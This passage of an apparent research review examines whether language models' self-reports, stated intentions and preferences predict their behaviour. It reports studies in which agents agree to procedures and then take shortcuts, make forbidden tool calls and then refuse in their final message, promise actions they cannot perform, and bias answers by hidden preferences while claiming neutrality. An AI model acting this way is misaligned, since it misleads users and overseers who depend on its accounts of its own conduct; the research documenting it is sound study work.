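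| Lying under pressure | +0.08 | +0.20 | +0.37 | +0.17 |
| Blackmail, leaks or letting someone die | +0.19 | +0.18 | +0.27 | +0.32 |
| Average | +0.04 | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 |

Seeing the items helped about as much when the question was about "capable AI agents in general" (+0.28) as when it was about "you" (+0.24). The difference is within sampling error, and the upper end of the 95% interval is an advantage of 0.03 for the question about "you".

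The +0.35 for other models' answers is less damaging than it looks because it comes from averaging several models' predictions. Averaging cancels some of their individual errors, so the result would tend to beat a single model's prediction even if no model had special information. A fairer comparison checks whether one model's answers fit its own behaviour better than they fit other models' behaviour. Those answers correlated at +0.27 with the model's own behaviour and +0.25 with other models' behaviour, an advantage of only 0.02.

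Blandfort and Pawar also checked whether models were treating the generic question as one about themselves. Its description of the situation still used "you", so a model might have imagined itself there and answered accordingly. They rewrote the description without "you", so that the two versions differed only in the subject of the final question. The results then differed by about 0.01, both with and without the exact items.

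In another control, a model saw its own measured rates on some conditions and predicted the rest, scoring +0.19. Claude Sonnet 4, given the same record, scored +0.28. Claude might simply be better at analyzing records, so the researchers also had the six smaller models read one another's. The smaller models did no better with their own records (+0.24) than with other models' (+0.25).

Repeated predictions agreed closely, so unstable answers don't explain the weak scores. Letting models avoid admitting to specific behaviours didn't help either. In one test, the models said only how many behaviours on a list they would show, not which ones, and the rates worked out from these counts had no correlation with behaviour.

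### How much there was to know

A model can't show self-knowledge on a test where all models behave alike. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the share of reliable variation in a model's behaviour that is specific to it as

1 − (*r* / *c*)²,

where *r* is the correlation between its rates and the other models' average rates, and *c* is the highest correlation a perfect predictor could reach given the noise in the measurements. If *r* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.9, the share is about 0.56.

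For accuracy by subject, the share was only about 0.04, so we can conclude little from the lack of self-knowledge there. The share was highest, about 0.97, for breaking the airline's rules. But that test had only seven conditions, and the models were given only the start of a long conversation, so they might have failed because the rest was hard to predict.

The demographic bias test is more informative. The share was about 0.76, the test had 33 conditions, and the models saw everything that defined each condition. The questions about "you" and about AI agents in general both scored +0.26.

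After Blandfort and Pawar removed what the other models' behaviour predicted, the models' answers about the exact items still correlated weakly with their own behaviour, at +0.12 on average and +0.15 on demographic bias. This could be a trace of self-knowledge, but the same correlation would appear if a model read the items more skilfully than the others.

Larger models showed no clear improvement. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, the frontier models' direct self-reports scored only 0.02 higher than the smaller models', but the 95% interval, from −0.12 to +0.17, is too wide to rule out a useful gain.

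### The flattering shift

The word "you" did change the level of the answers. On the six evaluations where a high rate means harmful behaviour, models gave rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general, and 9 points lower when they could see the exact items. On accuracy, where a high rate is good, models with only a description rated themselves 7 points higher than AI agents in general.

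This measures the difference between the answers to the two questions, not how accurate either answer is. For picking wrong answers for points, the rates the models gave for themselves were only 2 percentage points too low on average, while the rates they gave for other agents were 31 percentage points too high. But in most of the harmful cases, the self-report was too low, by as much as 42 percentage points for using a forbidden tool. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it is more exploratory than their main comparisons, which they fixed in advance.

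Part of the shift may come from how models interpret the question. In the rewording experiment, 72% of the answers about "you" were exactly 0, compared with 49% of those about AI agents in general. Models seem to read "Would you do this?" as asking for a statement of policy ("I would not"), and a question about agents in general as asking for an estimate of how often it happens. Spelling out the misconduct made the denials stronger. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average prediction for picking wrong answers fell from 75% to 0 once the prompt explained that the test measured this.

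### Training a model on its own record

If a model describes its own tendencies inaccurately, we could try to train it to describe them correctly. But this training may also change the tendencies, because a model's behaviour and its descriptions of that behaviour depend on the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Suppose the library's model backs down 30% of the time, and its owners fine-tune it to report that figure. The fine-tuning may also change how it handles objections, so that it now backs down 38% of the time but still reports 30%. The owners could measure the rate again and retrain the model, but this only works if the changes in behaviour get smaller each time.

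Blandfort and Pawar tried this with four models. They used the difference between how often a model endorses a behaviour when endorsing it means answering "yes" and how often it does so when endorsing it means answering "no". Training made all four models better at predicting this difference, but it also changed the difference itself.

| Model | Average change in the behaviour | Difference between the predictions' correlations with old and new behaviour |
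|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.269 | 0.20 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.117 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.051 | 0.01 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.042 | 0.01 |

Scoring the predictions against behaviour from before or after training made little difference for Gemma and DeepSeek. It made a large difference for Llama, so a researcher who measured behaviour only before training would have misjudged how well Llama predicted its own behaviour. Binder and colleagues partly avoided this problem by training the outside model on the behaviour of the already fine-tuned model.

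Training can also make a model easier for anyone to predict. After fine-tuning, Gemma's self-reports on demographic bias improved by 0.41, but predictions of its behaviour based only on other models' behaviour also improved by 0.12, because Gemma had become more typical. That leaves about 0.29 that might be specific to Gemma. Self-reports on sycophancy and accuracy did not improve consistently across the four models.

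Blandfort and Pawar then used the same kind of training as Binder and colleagues. Llama's accuracy at predicting properties of single answers rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the score for its direct self-reports about rates barely changed, from +0.18 to +0.19. Qwen3 30B's accuracy on single answers rose from 34.2% to 70.2%, and its score on rates rose from +0.13 to +0.20.

They suggest that this is because the activations that produce a single answer already contain information about it, while no single forward pass represents a rate across many situations. For a single answer, training only has to connect that information to the report. A rate depends on how the weights respond to each situation, so training could only teach the model to associate a kind of situation with a number, which would explain why the gains didn't spread.

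They present this as a hypothesis, and it has some difficulties. Betley and colleagues' risk-taking models described themselves correctly without training on self-description, so at least some broad tendencies can affect what a model says about itself. The hypothesis also can't fully explain the untrained models' poor results. When those models saw the exact items, they predicted their response to each one separately, which should have allowed them to simulate their answers. Perhaps models can simulate their answers but don't unless trained to, since Binder and colleagues' untrained models did poorly too. Blandfort and Pawar propose having a model write out its answer to each item before predicting its behaviour. If the predictions then improved, the problem would be that models don't simulate their answers unprompted.

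### Confidence and shared difficulty

A model's confidence can also be generic, reflecting only how hard a question looks to any model. Moran and Whiting (2026) tested this in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, using 20 models and six sets of questions on facts, law, mathematics and scientific code. They asked each model whether it could answer a question, and separately had it try.

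On factual questions, the models mostly agreed about which ones were hard but differed in how readily they predicted they could answer. Given an easy, a medium and a hard question, a cautious model might predict that it can answer only the easy one, while a bolder model predicts that it can answer the easy and medium ones. They disagree about the medium question even though they rank all three the same way.

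To test whether a model's predictions reflect knowledge specific to that model, Moran and Whiting compared models in pairs. If they do, a model that predicts it can answer a question should do better on it than a model that predicts it can't. The rank correlation between the difference in confidence and the difference in performance was only 0.037 on general knowledge and 0.025 on olympiad mathematics. Even these small correlations could arise without any knowledge of particular questions, because a stronger model that predicts success more often will tend to do better in these comparisons anyway. Among models with similar accuracy, the correlation disappeared.

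The exception was a set of mathematics problems, where the correlation was 0.072 and remained among equally accurate models. The effect appeared mainly when a reasoning model was paired with one that didn't reason. Many reasoning models had started solving the problem when asked whether they could. Moran and Whiting don't count this as self-knowledge, because the model is using its ability rather than assessing it. It resembles self-simulation carried out in writing, and it is still useful to someone deciding whether to trust the model.

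Other models' judgments often predicted a model's performance better than its own judgments did. Claude 3 Haiku's judgments of its own correctness on general knowledge had an AUROC of 0.62, compared with 0.75 for the average judgment of all the models. Some of this advantage comes from averaging, as with Blandfort and Pawar's +0.35. But a simple classifier that counted features such as "maybe" and "wait" in the model's reasoning also beat the model's own judgment on three of the six sets, so an outsider could learn more from the reasoning than from the model's yes or no.

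These results concern yes-or-no judgments made before the model commits to an answer, so they don't show that a rating of a particular answer, such as the library's 95%, is equally generic. In the delegation game, models' choices reflected some information about their own uncertainty beyond how hard a question looked, though Ackerman didn't use other models' uncertainty as a control there.

### Explanations that help predict behaviour

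A model's explanations can contain more specific information than its predicted rates. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) had 18 models make decisions about cases, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain their decisions. Another model then predicted what the first would decide about a case that differed from the original in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol. It did this once with the explanation and once without.

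The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, it adds 9 of the 30 percentage points still available, a gain of 30%. Across 7,000 pairs of cases on health, business and ethics, the gains ranged from 11% to 37% depending on the model, or 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy.

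Mayne and colleagues also tested explanations from other models that had made the same decision about the original case. These helped less than the model's own explanation, even when the other model was stronger, which they attribute partly to privileged access. This is evidence against the view that explanations only describe how assistants usually decide, since in that case it shouldn't matter which assistant wrote them.

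But their outsider had much less information than the one in Binder and colleagues' experiment. It had made the same decision once, perhaps for different reasons, and had no record of the first model's other decisions. The first model also may not have needed to examine itself to explain its decision. If it has learned that age matters a lot in heart disease, that will affect both its diagnoses and what it writes about them. Its explanation would then be specific to the model and useful to an overseer, but would not report how the model reached the decision.

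In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on which model gave the explanation, the explanation led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men rather than swerve into four women. It explained that it preferred not to intervene, but when the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve into the men.

### How far the findings conflict

Most of these findings are compatible, because the researchers asked models to report different things. Blandfort and Pawar reproduced the improvement that Binder and colleagues found in predicting single answers, but almost none of it carried over to predicting rates. Both studies tested backing down under pressure, and neither found a clear advantage for a model's own predictions.

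Mayne and colleagues' result could also hold even if models' predictions of their own conduct are generic. A model may reveal how it weighs a patient's age in one diagnosis and still be unable to predict how often it would break a rule. It also has less reason to present itself well when explaining a diagnosis than when predicting its conduct, but the GPT-5.2 example shows that a principle stated for one case may not hold in the next.

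The disagreement is about privileged access. Mayne and colleagues infer it from the advantage of a model's own explanations over outsiders' explanations, while Blandfort and Pawar found that outsiders did at least as well once they had the same information. Giving the outside explainer a record of the model's decisions on other patients could resolve this. If the model's own explanations still helped more, the case for privileged access would be much stronger.

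## Separating a report from the behaviour it may influence

A comparison with outsiders can show that a prediction is specific to one model, but not that the model would have behaved the same way if nobody had asked for the prediction. Suppose the library's model predicts that it will keep its correct answers when readers object, and it does so when a reader objects in the same conversation. The prediction may have primed that behaviour. In a new conversation without that prediction, the model may abandon a correct answer at the first objection.

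Kocielnik and colleagues looked for priming by comparing reports and behaviour from the same conversation with those from separate conversations. The report and the behaviour should still match across separate conversations if a stable feature of the model causes both, but not if the match comes from priming.

### Intentions in shared and separate conversations

Kocielnik and colleagues gave eleven models two kinds of questionnaire. The first followed the Theory of Planned Behaviour, which psychologists use to predict a specific action from what people say about it. The models rated statements about a specific policy from 1 to 7, for example that they intended to use independent judgement on the study's moral dilemmas, or that doing so would be sensible. The second was a standard personality test with 44 statements about broad traits, such as being talkative.

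The models then did one of four tasks. In the sycophancy task, they answered 52 moral dilemmas and answered each again after the user suggested the opposite answer. In a card game, they chose how many cards to turn over in each of 20 rounds. Turning over more cards could earn more points, but a losing card wiped out the round's gains. In the honesty task, they rated their confidence in 30 answers, then rated it again when shown each answer. In the implicit bias task, they sorted words such as "peace" and "violence" between two social groups.

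Each task had two policies, such as using independent judgement or deferring to the user when uncertain. The researchers ran each model under 27 combinations of settings for each policy, and correlated the model's rating of the policy with how closely it followed that policy.

| Task | What the model rated | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Attitude to the policy | +0.67 | +0.53 |
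| Sycophancy | Intention to follow it | +0.47 | −0.07 |
| Card game | Intention to follow it | +0.22 | +0.12 |
| Implicit bias | Intention to follow it | −0.59 | −0.66 |

In a shared conversation, the correlation over the first three tasks was +0.40, not far below the roughly 0.47 that studies of people find between intentions and actions. The best correlations for the broad personality traits on those tasks were +0.06 and +0.07, within sampling error of zero.

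Collecting the self-report and the behaviour in separate conversations removed the link between them for sycophancy. The drop for the card game was within sampling error, but the link there was already weak. With the tasks pooled, only two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive correlation. Qwen3 235B's correlation fell from +0.72 to −0.14.

### The question can prime the model too

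The sycophancy results show how much a questionnaire can change behaviour. The models switched to the user's answer in about 0% of dilemmas when they had been asked about independent judgement earlier in the conversation, 43% when they had been asked about deferring when uncertain, and 55% when there was no questionnaire. An auditor who asked about independence and then tested it in the same conversation would have seen almost no sycophancy.

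The models seem to have followed whichever policy the questionnaire mentioned, however strongly they had endorsed it in their ratings. Changing the policy in the questionnaire changed their sycophantic behaviour far more than it changed the ratings. Across matched runs under the two policies, a larger difference in stated intention did not go with a larger difference in behaviour (the correlation was −0.02).

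A questionnaire that fails to predict a model's behaviour can still change it. Even the personality test, which mentions none of the policies, affected what the models did next. After taking it, they switched answers in 17% of the dilemmas and turned over 13.2 cards per round in the card game, compared with 8.9 without a questionnaire. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that answering such questions makes values and traits more prominent in the conversation, which affects what the model writes afterwards.

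### What carried over between conversations

The honesty result looks like the best evidence for a common cause, but most of its average correlation of +0.53 comes from three models at +0.86 or more. Seven of the other eight were at +0.15 or below. The "behaviour" in this task was itself a pair of confidence ratings, so the remaining correlation is between two kinds of self-report and doesn't show that a stated attitude predicts an action such as backing down.

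Implicit bias is the exception, because the correlation was strongly negative in both conditions. Kocielnik and colleagues compare this to people who try to suppress a bias and show more of it as a result. On their reading, the models that intend most strongly to be unbiased give the most stereotyped answers.

A simpler explanation is that the negative correlation may come from the scoring. Suppose a model rates its intention to sort words without bias at 7 and its intention to sort them by quick intuition at 3, then gives the same stereotyped answers in both cases. Those answers score low for following the unbiased policy and high for following the intuitive one. The higher intention goes with the lower score, so the correlation is negative even though the intention had no effect on the bias. This fits the finding that the models sorted words almost identically with and without the questionnaire.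 Models with a stronger average intention also followed the policies about as closely as the others did. The models said they preferred to be unbiased but gave stereotyped answers, so their reports failed to predict their behaviour, but this isn't evidence that intending to be unbiased made them more biased.

The same feature of the scoring limits what the positive correlations can show. For honesty, sycophancy and implicit bias, the results fell into two clusters, one for each policy. A model can therefore get a high correlation just by giving the higher rating to the policy it follows. Such a correlation would be useful to know about, but it wouldn't show that a rating of 7 means a stronger tendency than a rating of 6.

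Two models had negative correlations overall in the shared conversation. Phi-4's was only −0.11, which is within sampling error of zero, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was −0.53, and it was negative on honesty and sycophancy as well as implicit bias. Claude's correlation was +0.10 in separate conversations, so its statements don't reliably predict the opposite of what it will do. Llama 3.3 70B's correlation rose from +0.38 to +0.66 when the conversations were separate. Priming by the report can't explain this increase, because the report was no longer in view. Perhaps the questionnaire disturbed a tendency that was clearer without it.

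Kocielnik and colleagues also tried giving the models a stable identity, using 30 character descriptions such as a retired businessman or a football coach. This made the self-reports more consistent between conversations, but it did not create a link between self-reports and behaviour in any model that had lacked one. Consistent answers are therefore weak evidence that a model's self-reports describe its behaviour.

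The instructions for the specific questionnaires told the models to answer as a study participant and not to mention being an AI. Some ratings may therefore describe how the models expected a human participant to respond. A library asking its model how it handles objections should leave that instruction out.

### Announcing a decision and carrying it out

An agent is a model that can take actions, usually by calling software tools. Its statements about what it will do often come just before it acts, so we might expect them to be more accurate than answers to a questionnaire. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, tested this with models playing Texas Hold'em poker. The models reasoned in writing, announced a decision on a labelled line, and then gave their move in a format the game software could read.

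Wang compared two ways of finding the announced decision. The first searched the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise" and took the last one. The decision found this way differed from the actual move 26.4% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 22.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Most of these mismatches were search errors, because the reasoning also mentions rejected moves and the search often picked one of those. When Wang read the labelled line instead, the mismatch fell to 0.7% and 1.8%. It was 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner, though only 62% of that model's responses included the label.

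These low rates don't show that the announcement revealed an existing tendency. The move came right after the announced decision in the same reply, so the model could match the two by copying one word. Agreement would be near-perfect here whether the announcement primed the move or a common cause produced both.

The reasoning was a less reliable guide to the decision. In another test, Wang had the models state their chance of winning and the pot odds, which are the cost of staying in divided by the pot including that cost. They also restated a rule: fold if the chance is below the pot odds, raise if it is more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call. In one hand, Haiku gave its chance as 0.42 and the pot odds as 0.167, so it should have raised, but it announced a call. Such misapplications made up 33.4% of the Haiku errors that Wang could classify and 8.4% of DeepSeek's. Of Haiku's misapplications,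 99.5% were too cautious. Telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically cut misapplications from 13.9% of its decisions to 6.8%.

An announced decision predicted the move much better than the stated rule predicted the decision. Similarly, in Joshi's chess experiment, the models' stated beliefs about the royal piece didn't predict their captures, even when both appeared in the same reply.

### Agreeing to a procedure and then taking a shortcut

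Carrying out a promise usually takes more than repeating a word, and a promise that is still in the conversation doesn't always produce the promised behaviour. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) told agents to open files one at a time, without scripts or helper agents. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed in all ten trials and then processed the files in a batch every time, even though its agreement was still in the conversation.

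When Shin removed the tools that made the shortcut possible, overall compliance rose from 0% to about 75%. The agents could follow the procedure but usually didn't if there was a quicker way. Compliance also depended on the task, at 97% for keeping an audit trail but only 4% for masking personal details. Shin argues that training rewards agreeable text without checking the agent's actions. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that the agents' agreement didn't show what they would do when a shortcut was available.

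*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) asked agents about their commitment to the rules before putting them under pressure. The agents expressed a strong commitment in every run, then broke the rules in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs, depending on the model. They usually did what they had said, but because they made the same commitment every time, an overseer couldn't have used it to predict in which runs they would break the rules.

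Another agent's choices can also affect whether a model does what it promised. *From Apology to Action* (2026) had models play repeated games in which each could cooperate or defect. In one exchange, Gemini said it would cooperate in the next round, and both players did. In another, Claude proposed cooperation and then defected while its opponent cooperated. These are selected examples, so they show that both outcomes occur but not how often.

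### Refusing in words after making the call

A refusal can also misrepresent what an agent has already done. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models simulated tools for handling sensitive information, such as patient records, and asked the models to misuse them. They scored the final message and the tool calls separately. Even when the instructions stressed safety, the model made a forbidden call and then refused in its final message in 219 of roughly 4,500 attempts.

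With the safety instructions, the share of refusals that came with a forbidden tool call ranged from 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 31.3% for DeepSeek V3.2. With instructions that encouraged tool use, the share reached 79.3% for GPT-5.2 (211 of 266 refusals).

Cartagena and Teixeira identified refusals from the final message, which came after all the tool calls, so these figures don't measure how often a model announced a refusal and then broke it. A model may have fetched the records, seen that they were sensitive and declined to share them. That is better than disclosing them, but someone who read only the final message could wrongly conclude that the model had never accessed the records. The scoring also flagged some legitimate requests as violations (14.2% for DeepSeek, at most 4.5% for the others), so DeepSeek's rate may be somewhat too high.

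One of their examples does involve a statement made before the action. In its written reasoning, Claude recognised a prompt as an attempt to manipulate it and resolved to follow good security practice. It then tried to read four sensitive credentials, reasoning that the access controls would stop anything improper. Its stated intention sounded safe, but it had relied on other software to decide whether to allow access.

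Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that models produce text and choose tools through partly separate processes, and that safety training mainly affects the text. This could also explain Shin's result, but neither study looked inside the models. Poker moves aren't a good test of the idea, because the model writes both its decision and its move as text, next to each other.

### Promises the agent has no way to keep

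An agent can also promise something that its software doesn't allow. A chatbot that runs only when the user writes can't keep the promise "I will remind you tomorrow." *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calls this an empty commitment. Unlike Shin's broken agreements, it is false from the start, and an overseer can detect it by comparing the reply with the agent's tools, without waiting to see what happens.

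Tang and colleagues tested models on 293 requests for reminders, callbacks, monitoring and similar services. Four open models of 8 to 14 billion parameters, which had no tools and no information about when they would run again, failed in 45.9% of replies. They promised something they couldn't do in 37.2% of replies and claimed to have already done it in 8.7%. The researchers used another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, to help label the replies. A comparison with human labels showed that this labelling flagged too many failures, but the rate was still at least 31.5% after a generous correction for false alarms.

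GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4% of replies, though it helped judge its own answers. It usually explained that it couldn't do what the user wanted.

When the open models had a scheduling tool, their failure rate fell to 14.8%. The tool made some promises possible to keep, but the models didn't make the call for 7.6% of the promises that required one, even after Tang and colleagues excluded replies that mainly asked the user for details. The rate for GPT-6.1 Sol was 1.2%.

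Tang and colleagues then tried three remedies. Telling the open models when they could run and what they could remember cut failures from 45.9% to 25.0% when they had no tools, but made no difference when they had a scheduler. A stricter instruction to call the right tool or decline cut failures by 40.6 percentage points without tools, but with a scheduler it made the models refuse more reminders they could have set. Checking each reply and rewriting the faulty ones cut failures by 42.5 points without tools and caused fewer needless refusals, but it only corrects what the agent tells the user and doesn't set the reminder.

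The first remedy suggests that many empty promises come from a wrong picture of the agent's situation, not from a change of mind. "I'll remind you tomorrow" is what a human assistant would say, so these promises fit the generic account better than the action-tendency account. Telling the models about their situation didn't reduce the promises made without calling an available scheduler, so those need another explanation.

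### Measuring behaviour without the report in view

To test whether its model's statements predict how the model treats readers, the library should first measure the behaviour without asking about it. Simulated readers could object to correct answers in many subjects, each in a new conversation, while the library records how often the model backs down. In separate conversations, the library could ask the model how often it would back down in each subject. If the predictions are higher for the subjects where the model backs down more, they carry information that doesn't depend on priming. The library would still need to compare them with other models' predictions to find out whether the information is specific to its own model.

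A study could next ask the model how often it will back down and raise the objection in the same conversation. Suppose the model predicts 5% and backs down 5% of the time in this test, but backs down 30% of the time when nobody has asked for a prediction. The prediction matches the model's behaviour in the shared conversation but is 25 percentage points too low for ordinary conversations.

The library should also reverse the order, so that the reader objects first and the software asks about the behaviour afterwards. If the report matches the behaviour only in this order, the model may be taking its answer from the conversation. Its report could still be a useful summary of what happened, but anyone else with the transcript could also write one. Kocielnik and colleagues always put the questionnaire first, so their results can't show how much the reports would have changed if the behaviour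 had come first.

A further test would separate the question's effect from the answer's. The library could keep the question in the conversation but replace the model's "I would stand by it" with "I would back down" before the reader objects. If the behaviour changes with the inserted answer, the report influences it. If the behaviour is the same with either answer but differs from conversations without the question, the question probably causes the difference.

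If asking the question makes the model stand by more of its correct answers, the library may want to include it in every conversation. The library would then be using the question as an instruction, and should also check whether the question makes the model defend more of its wrong answers.

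## Comparing stated preferences with choices

Suppose a library asks its language model whether it would rather answer questions about local history or about celebrities, and the model says local history. The library could then show the model one question of each kind and let it choose which to answer. The library could also check, without asking about preferences, whether the model works more carefully when the work would benefit local history.

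People use the word "preference" for three things that can differ in the same model. A stated preference is what the model reports valuing. A revealed preference is the option it picks when it has to choose. An outcome is an incentive if the model works harder to bring it about, even when nobody asks about preferences.

Stated and revealed preferences are hard to distinguish in language models. A shopper's choice costs money, but when a model is asked which of two outcomes it prefers, usually nothing happens after it names one, so its choice is close to another self-report.

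### Fitting a ranking to paired choices

*Utility Engineering* (2025) describes a way to turn many such choices into a ranking. Each outcome gets a utility, a number for how strongly the model prefers it. Because models don't always choose consistently, the utility varies around an average *μ* with variance *σ*², following a bell curve. The model picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment, so the probability that it picks A over B is

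P(A over B) = Φ((*μ*_A − *μ*_B) / √(*σ*²_A + *σ*²_B)),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. Fitting the ranking means finding the averages and variances that make the observed choices most likely.

Suppose a model chooses to save elephants over pandas 84% of the time, and pandas over cockroaches 69% of the time. Let every variance be 0.5, so that the denominator is 1. Since Φ(1) is about 0.84 and Φ(0.5) is about 0.69, the utility of elephants must be 1 higher than that of pandas, and the utility of pandas 0.5 higher than that of cockroaches. Only the differences matter, so we can set cockroaches at 0, pandas at 0.5 and elephants at 1.5. The model should then choose elephants over cockroaches, a pair we haven't seen it choose between, 93% of the time, because Φ(1.5) is about 0.93. If it usually chose cockroaches instead, its choices would form a cycle, and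 no set of utilities would fit them well.

*Utility Engineering* found that larger models are less likely to make circular choices, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. But a consistent ranking doesn't show that a model cares about the outcomes. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that models can also rank the same items alphabetically with near-perfect consistency, which nobody would take as evidence that they care about alphabetical order.

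### Preferred outcomes as incentives

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted four preference rankings for each of seven models, covering outcomes that involved religions, animals, countries and political policies. The 28 rankings predicted choices left out of the fitting with a mean accuracy of 0.944 and a minimum of 0.889. Most of the preferences were unsurprising, such as saving more lives over fewer. But according to *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a blog post about the study, the models also valued people from sub-Saharan Africa far above western Europeans, and atheists and Muslims far above Christians. Such preferences would be alarming if models acted on them.

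To test this, Zhou and Ackerman had the models enter writing competitions. They told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome, such as a project to save 60 giant pandas. In each comparison, the same model wrote two entries on the same subject, one for an outcome in the top third of its own ranking and one for an outcome in the bottom third. Three judge models then picked the better entry without seeing the promised outcomes. The 8,400 comparisons covered essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese.

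Zhou and Ackerman also changed the prompt in other ways to check that the models could vary the quality of their work and that the judges would notice.

| Entry whose wins the judges' verdicts count | Entry it competed against | Share of wins, without ties | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | Dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7% to 53.6% |
| Instruction to make the greatest possible effort | No such instruction | 76.8% | 71.8% to 81.8% |
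| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1% to 65.7% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% | 35.7% to 45.3% |

The effort instruction clearly improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, while preferred outcomes did so in none. According to the blog post, the researchers first tried standard tests of science, mathematics and coding, but even the strongest urging to try harder didn't raise the scores, so those tests could not have shown an effect of preferred outcomes either.

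Several other explanations for the missing effect look unlikely. Larger differences in utility didn't produce larger differences in quality, and letting the models reason before writing essays didn't change the result. The models also had room to improve, since the effort instruction had produced better entries than the ordinary prompt, but entries written for a preferred outcome did no better than the ordinary ones (48.6% of wins).

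An effort instruction differs from an incentive, though, because it tells the model what kind of text to write, and training teaches models to follow instructions. The harmful outcomes are a closer comparison because they appear in the same place in the prompt as the preferred ones. Models wrote worse entries when winning would fund something like bioweapons research, so they do take the promised outcome into account. This also weakens one reader's suggestion that the models ignored the outcomes because they could tell the competition was fake. But the models may have been reacting only to the kind of content that training teaches them to avoid.

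Dislike may affect models' work more than liking does. The preferred outcome did win more often where the difference in utility was largest. The blog post attributes this to political policies, where models seem to have written worse entries for the policies they disliked rather than better ones for those they liked.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that preferences found through paired choices don't motivate models and aren't necessarily a safety concern. Their experiment supports this only for writing quality in models below the frontier. A preference could still affect other behaviour, such as whom a model recommends for a donation.

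### Preferences in advice, refusals and answers

Slama and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, had five unnamed frontier models choose between all pairs of 72 possible donation recipients. The rankings from these choices agreed closely with the rankings the models gave directly (correlations of 0.91 to 0.92). The researchers then observed the models' behaviour in separate conversations, so that a stated preference couldn't prime it.

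| Behaviour in a separate conversation | Relation to the model's preferences |
|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two recipients to support | Correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Dividing $100,000 among recipients | Correlations of 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refusing to give donation advice | More refusals for less-preferred recipients, correlations of 0.57 to 0.83 |
| Answering reading questions to win money for a recipient | More accurate for preferred recipients in two models, less accurate in one, no clear relation in two |
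| Completing agent tasks to win money for a recipient | No detectable relation in any model |

The advice result is less impressive than it looks because asking which recipient a model prefers is much like asking which one a user should support. The advice prompt also described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged the model to use its own preferences. The refusals are more interesting, since nobody asked the models to express a preference by refusing. But controversy about a recipient might cause both its low ranking and the refusals, and Slama and colleagues don't claim to have shown that the preferences caused the behaviour.

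The effects on accuracy were tiny. One model answered 89.5% of the reading questions correctly for its favourite recipients and 88.9% for its least favourite. The agent tasks used only ten recipients per model, so an effect of that size could easily have gone undetected. Slama and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful may outweigh their preferences when a user needs a task done well.

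A model's stated reason for refusing can also hide a preference. On the reading questions, one model refused more often when a correct answer would benefit a recipient it ranked low. In those cases, it was also more likely to say that answering would be cheating, although that objection would apply to any recipient.

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found in *Value Leakage* that models' preferences affected their answers when users had explicitly or implicitly asked for neutrality. The researchers asked models how much they liked various leisure activities, then, in a separate conversation, asked them to pick at random between two activities as a tiebreaker for a user. The GPT and Gemini models and some Claude models more often picked the activities they had said they liked. They did so even when they had a clock they could use to make a random choice, and they mostly presented their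 picks as random.

In another test, a user asked for an accurate estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user also mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate was below 40 million, and to a bad cause otherwise. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 began with an estimate of 54 million, kept lowering its assumptions, and ended at 36 million. It repeatedly said that it was ignoring the bet and giving its honest estimate, but this self-report was false and the final estimate was biased.

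These findings seem to conflict with the competition study, but the models had different ways of affecting the outcome. In the giraffe test, the model could secure the good donation just by writing a smaller number, whereas in the competitions it had to write a better essay, which the prompt already asked it to do. The giraffe test also contrasted good causes with bad ones, which makes it more like the competition with harmful outcomes. In an exploratory experiment that conflicts more directly with the competition study, Betley and colleagues found that models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient.

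Self-ratings can also predict which tasks a model chooses. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), models rated their motivation for individual tasks, then chose between two tasks in a separate conversation and did the one they chose. When a model made the same choice twice, it had rated the chosen task an average of 12 points higher than the other. One objection, from the blog post about the competition study, is that a model's liking for a task may be a prediction of how well it will do the task. The competitions avoid this problem by keeping the task the same and changing only the outcome.

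In most of these results, a model's preferences affect what it does when it has to choose and the request leaves the choice open, but have little effect when the request already specifies what counts as good work. The money transfers are an exception, and nobody has yet tested this pattern by varying how much a request leaves open.

### Letting a model say that it depends

The gap between stated and revealed preferences also depends on how researchers ask the questions. *Mind the Gap: How Elicitation Protocols Shape the Stated-Revealed Preference Gap in Language Models* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) studied 24 models and 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and creativity. The models stated their preferences by comparing the values in the abstract and revealed them by choosing what to do in 3,000 described dilemmas. The researchers calculated the rank correlation between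 the two orderings of the values.

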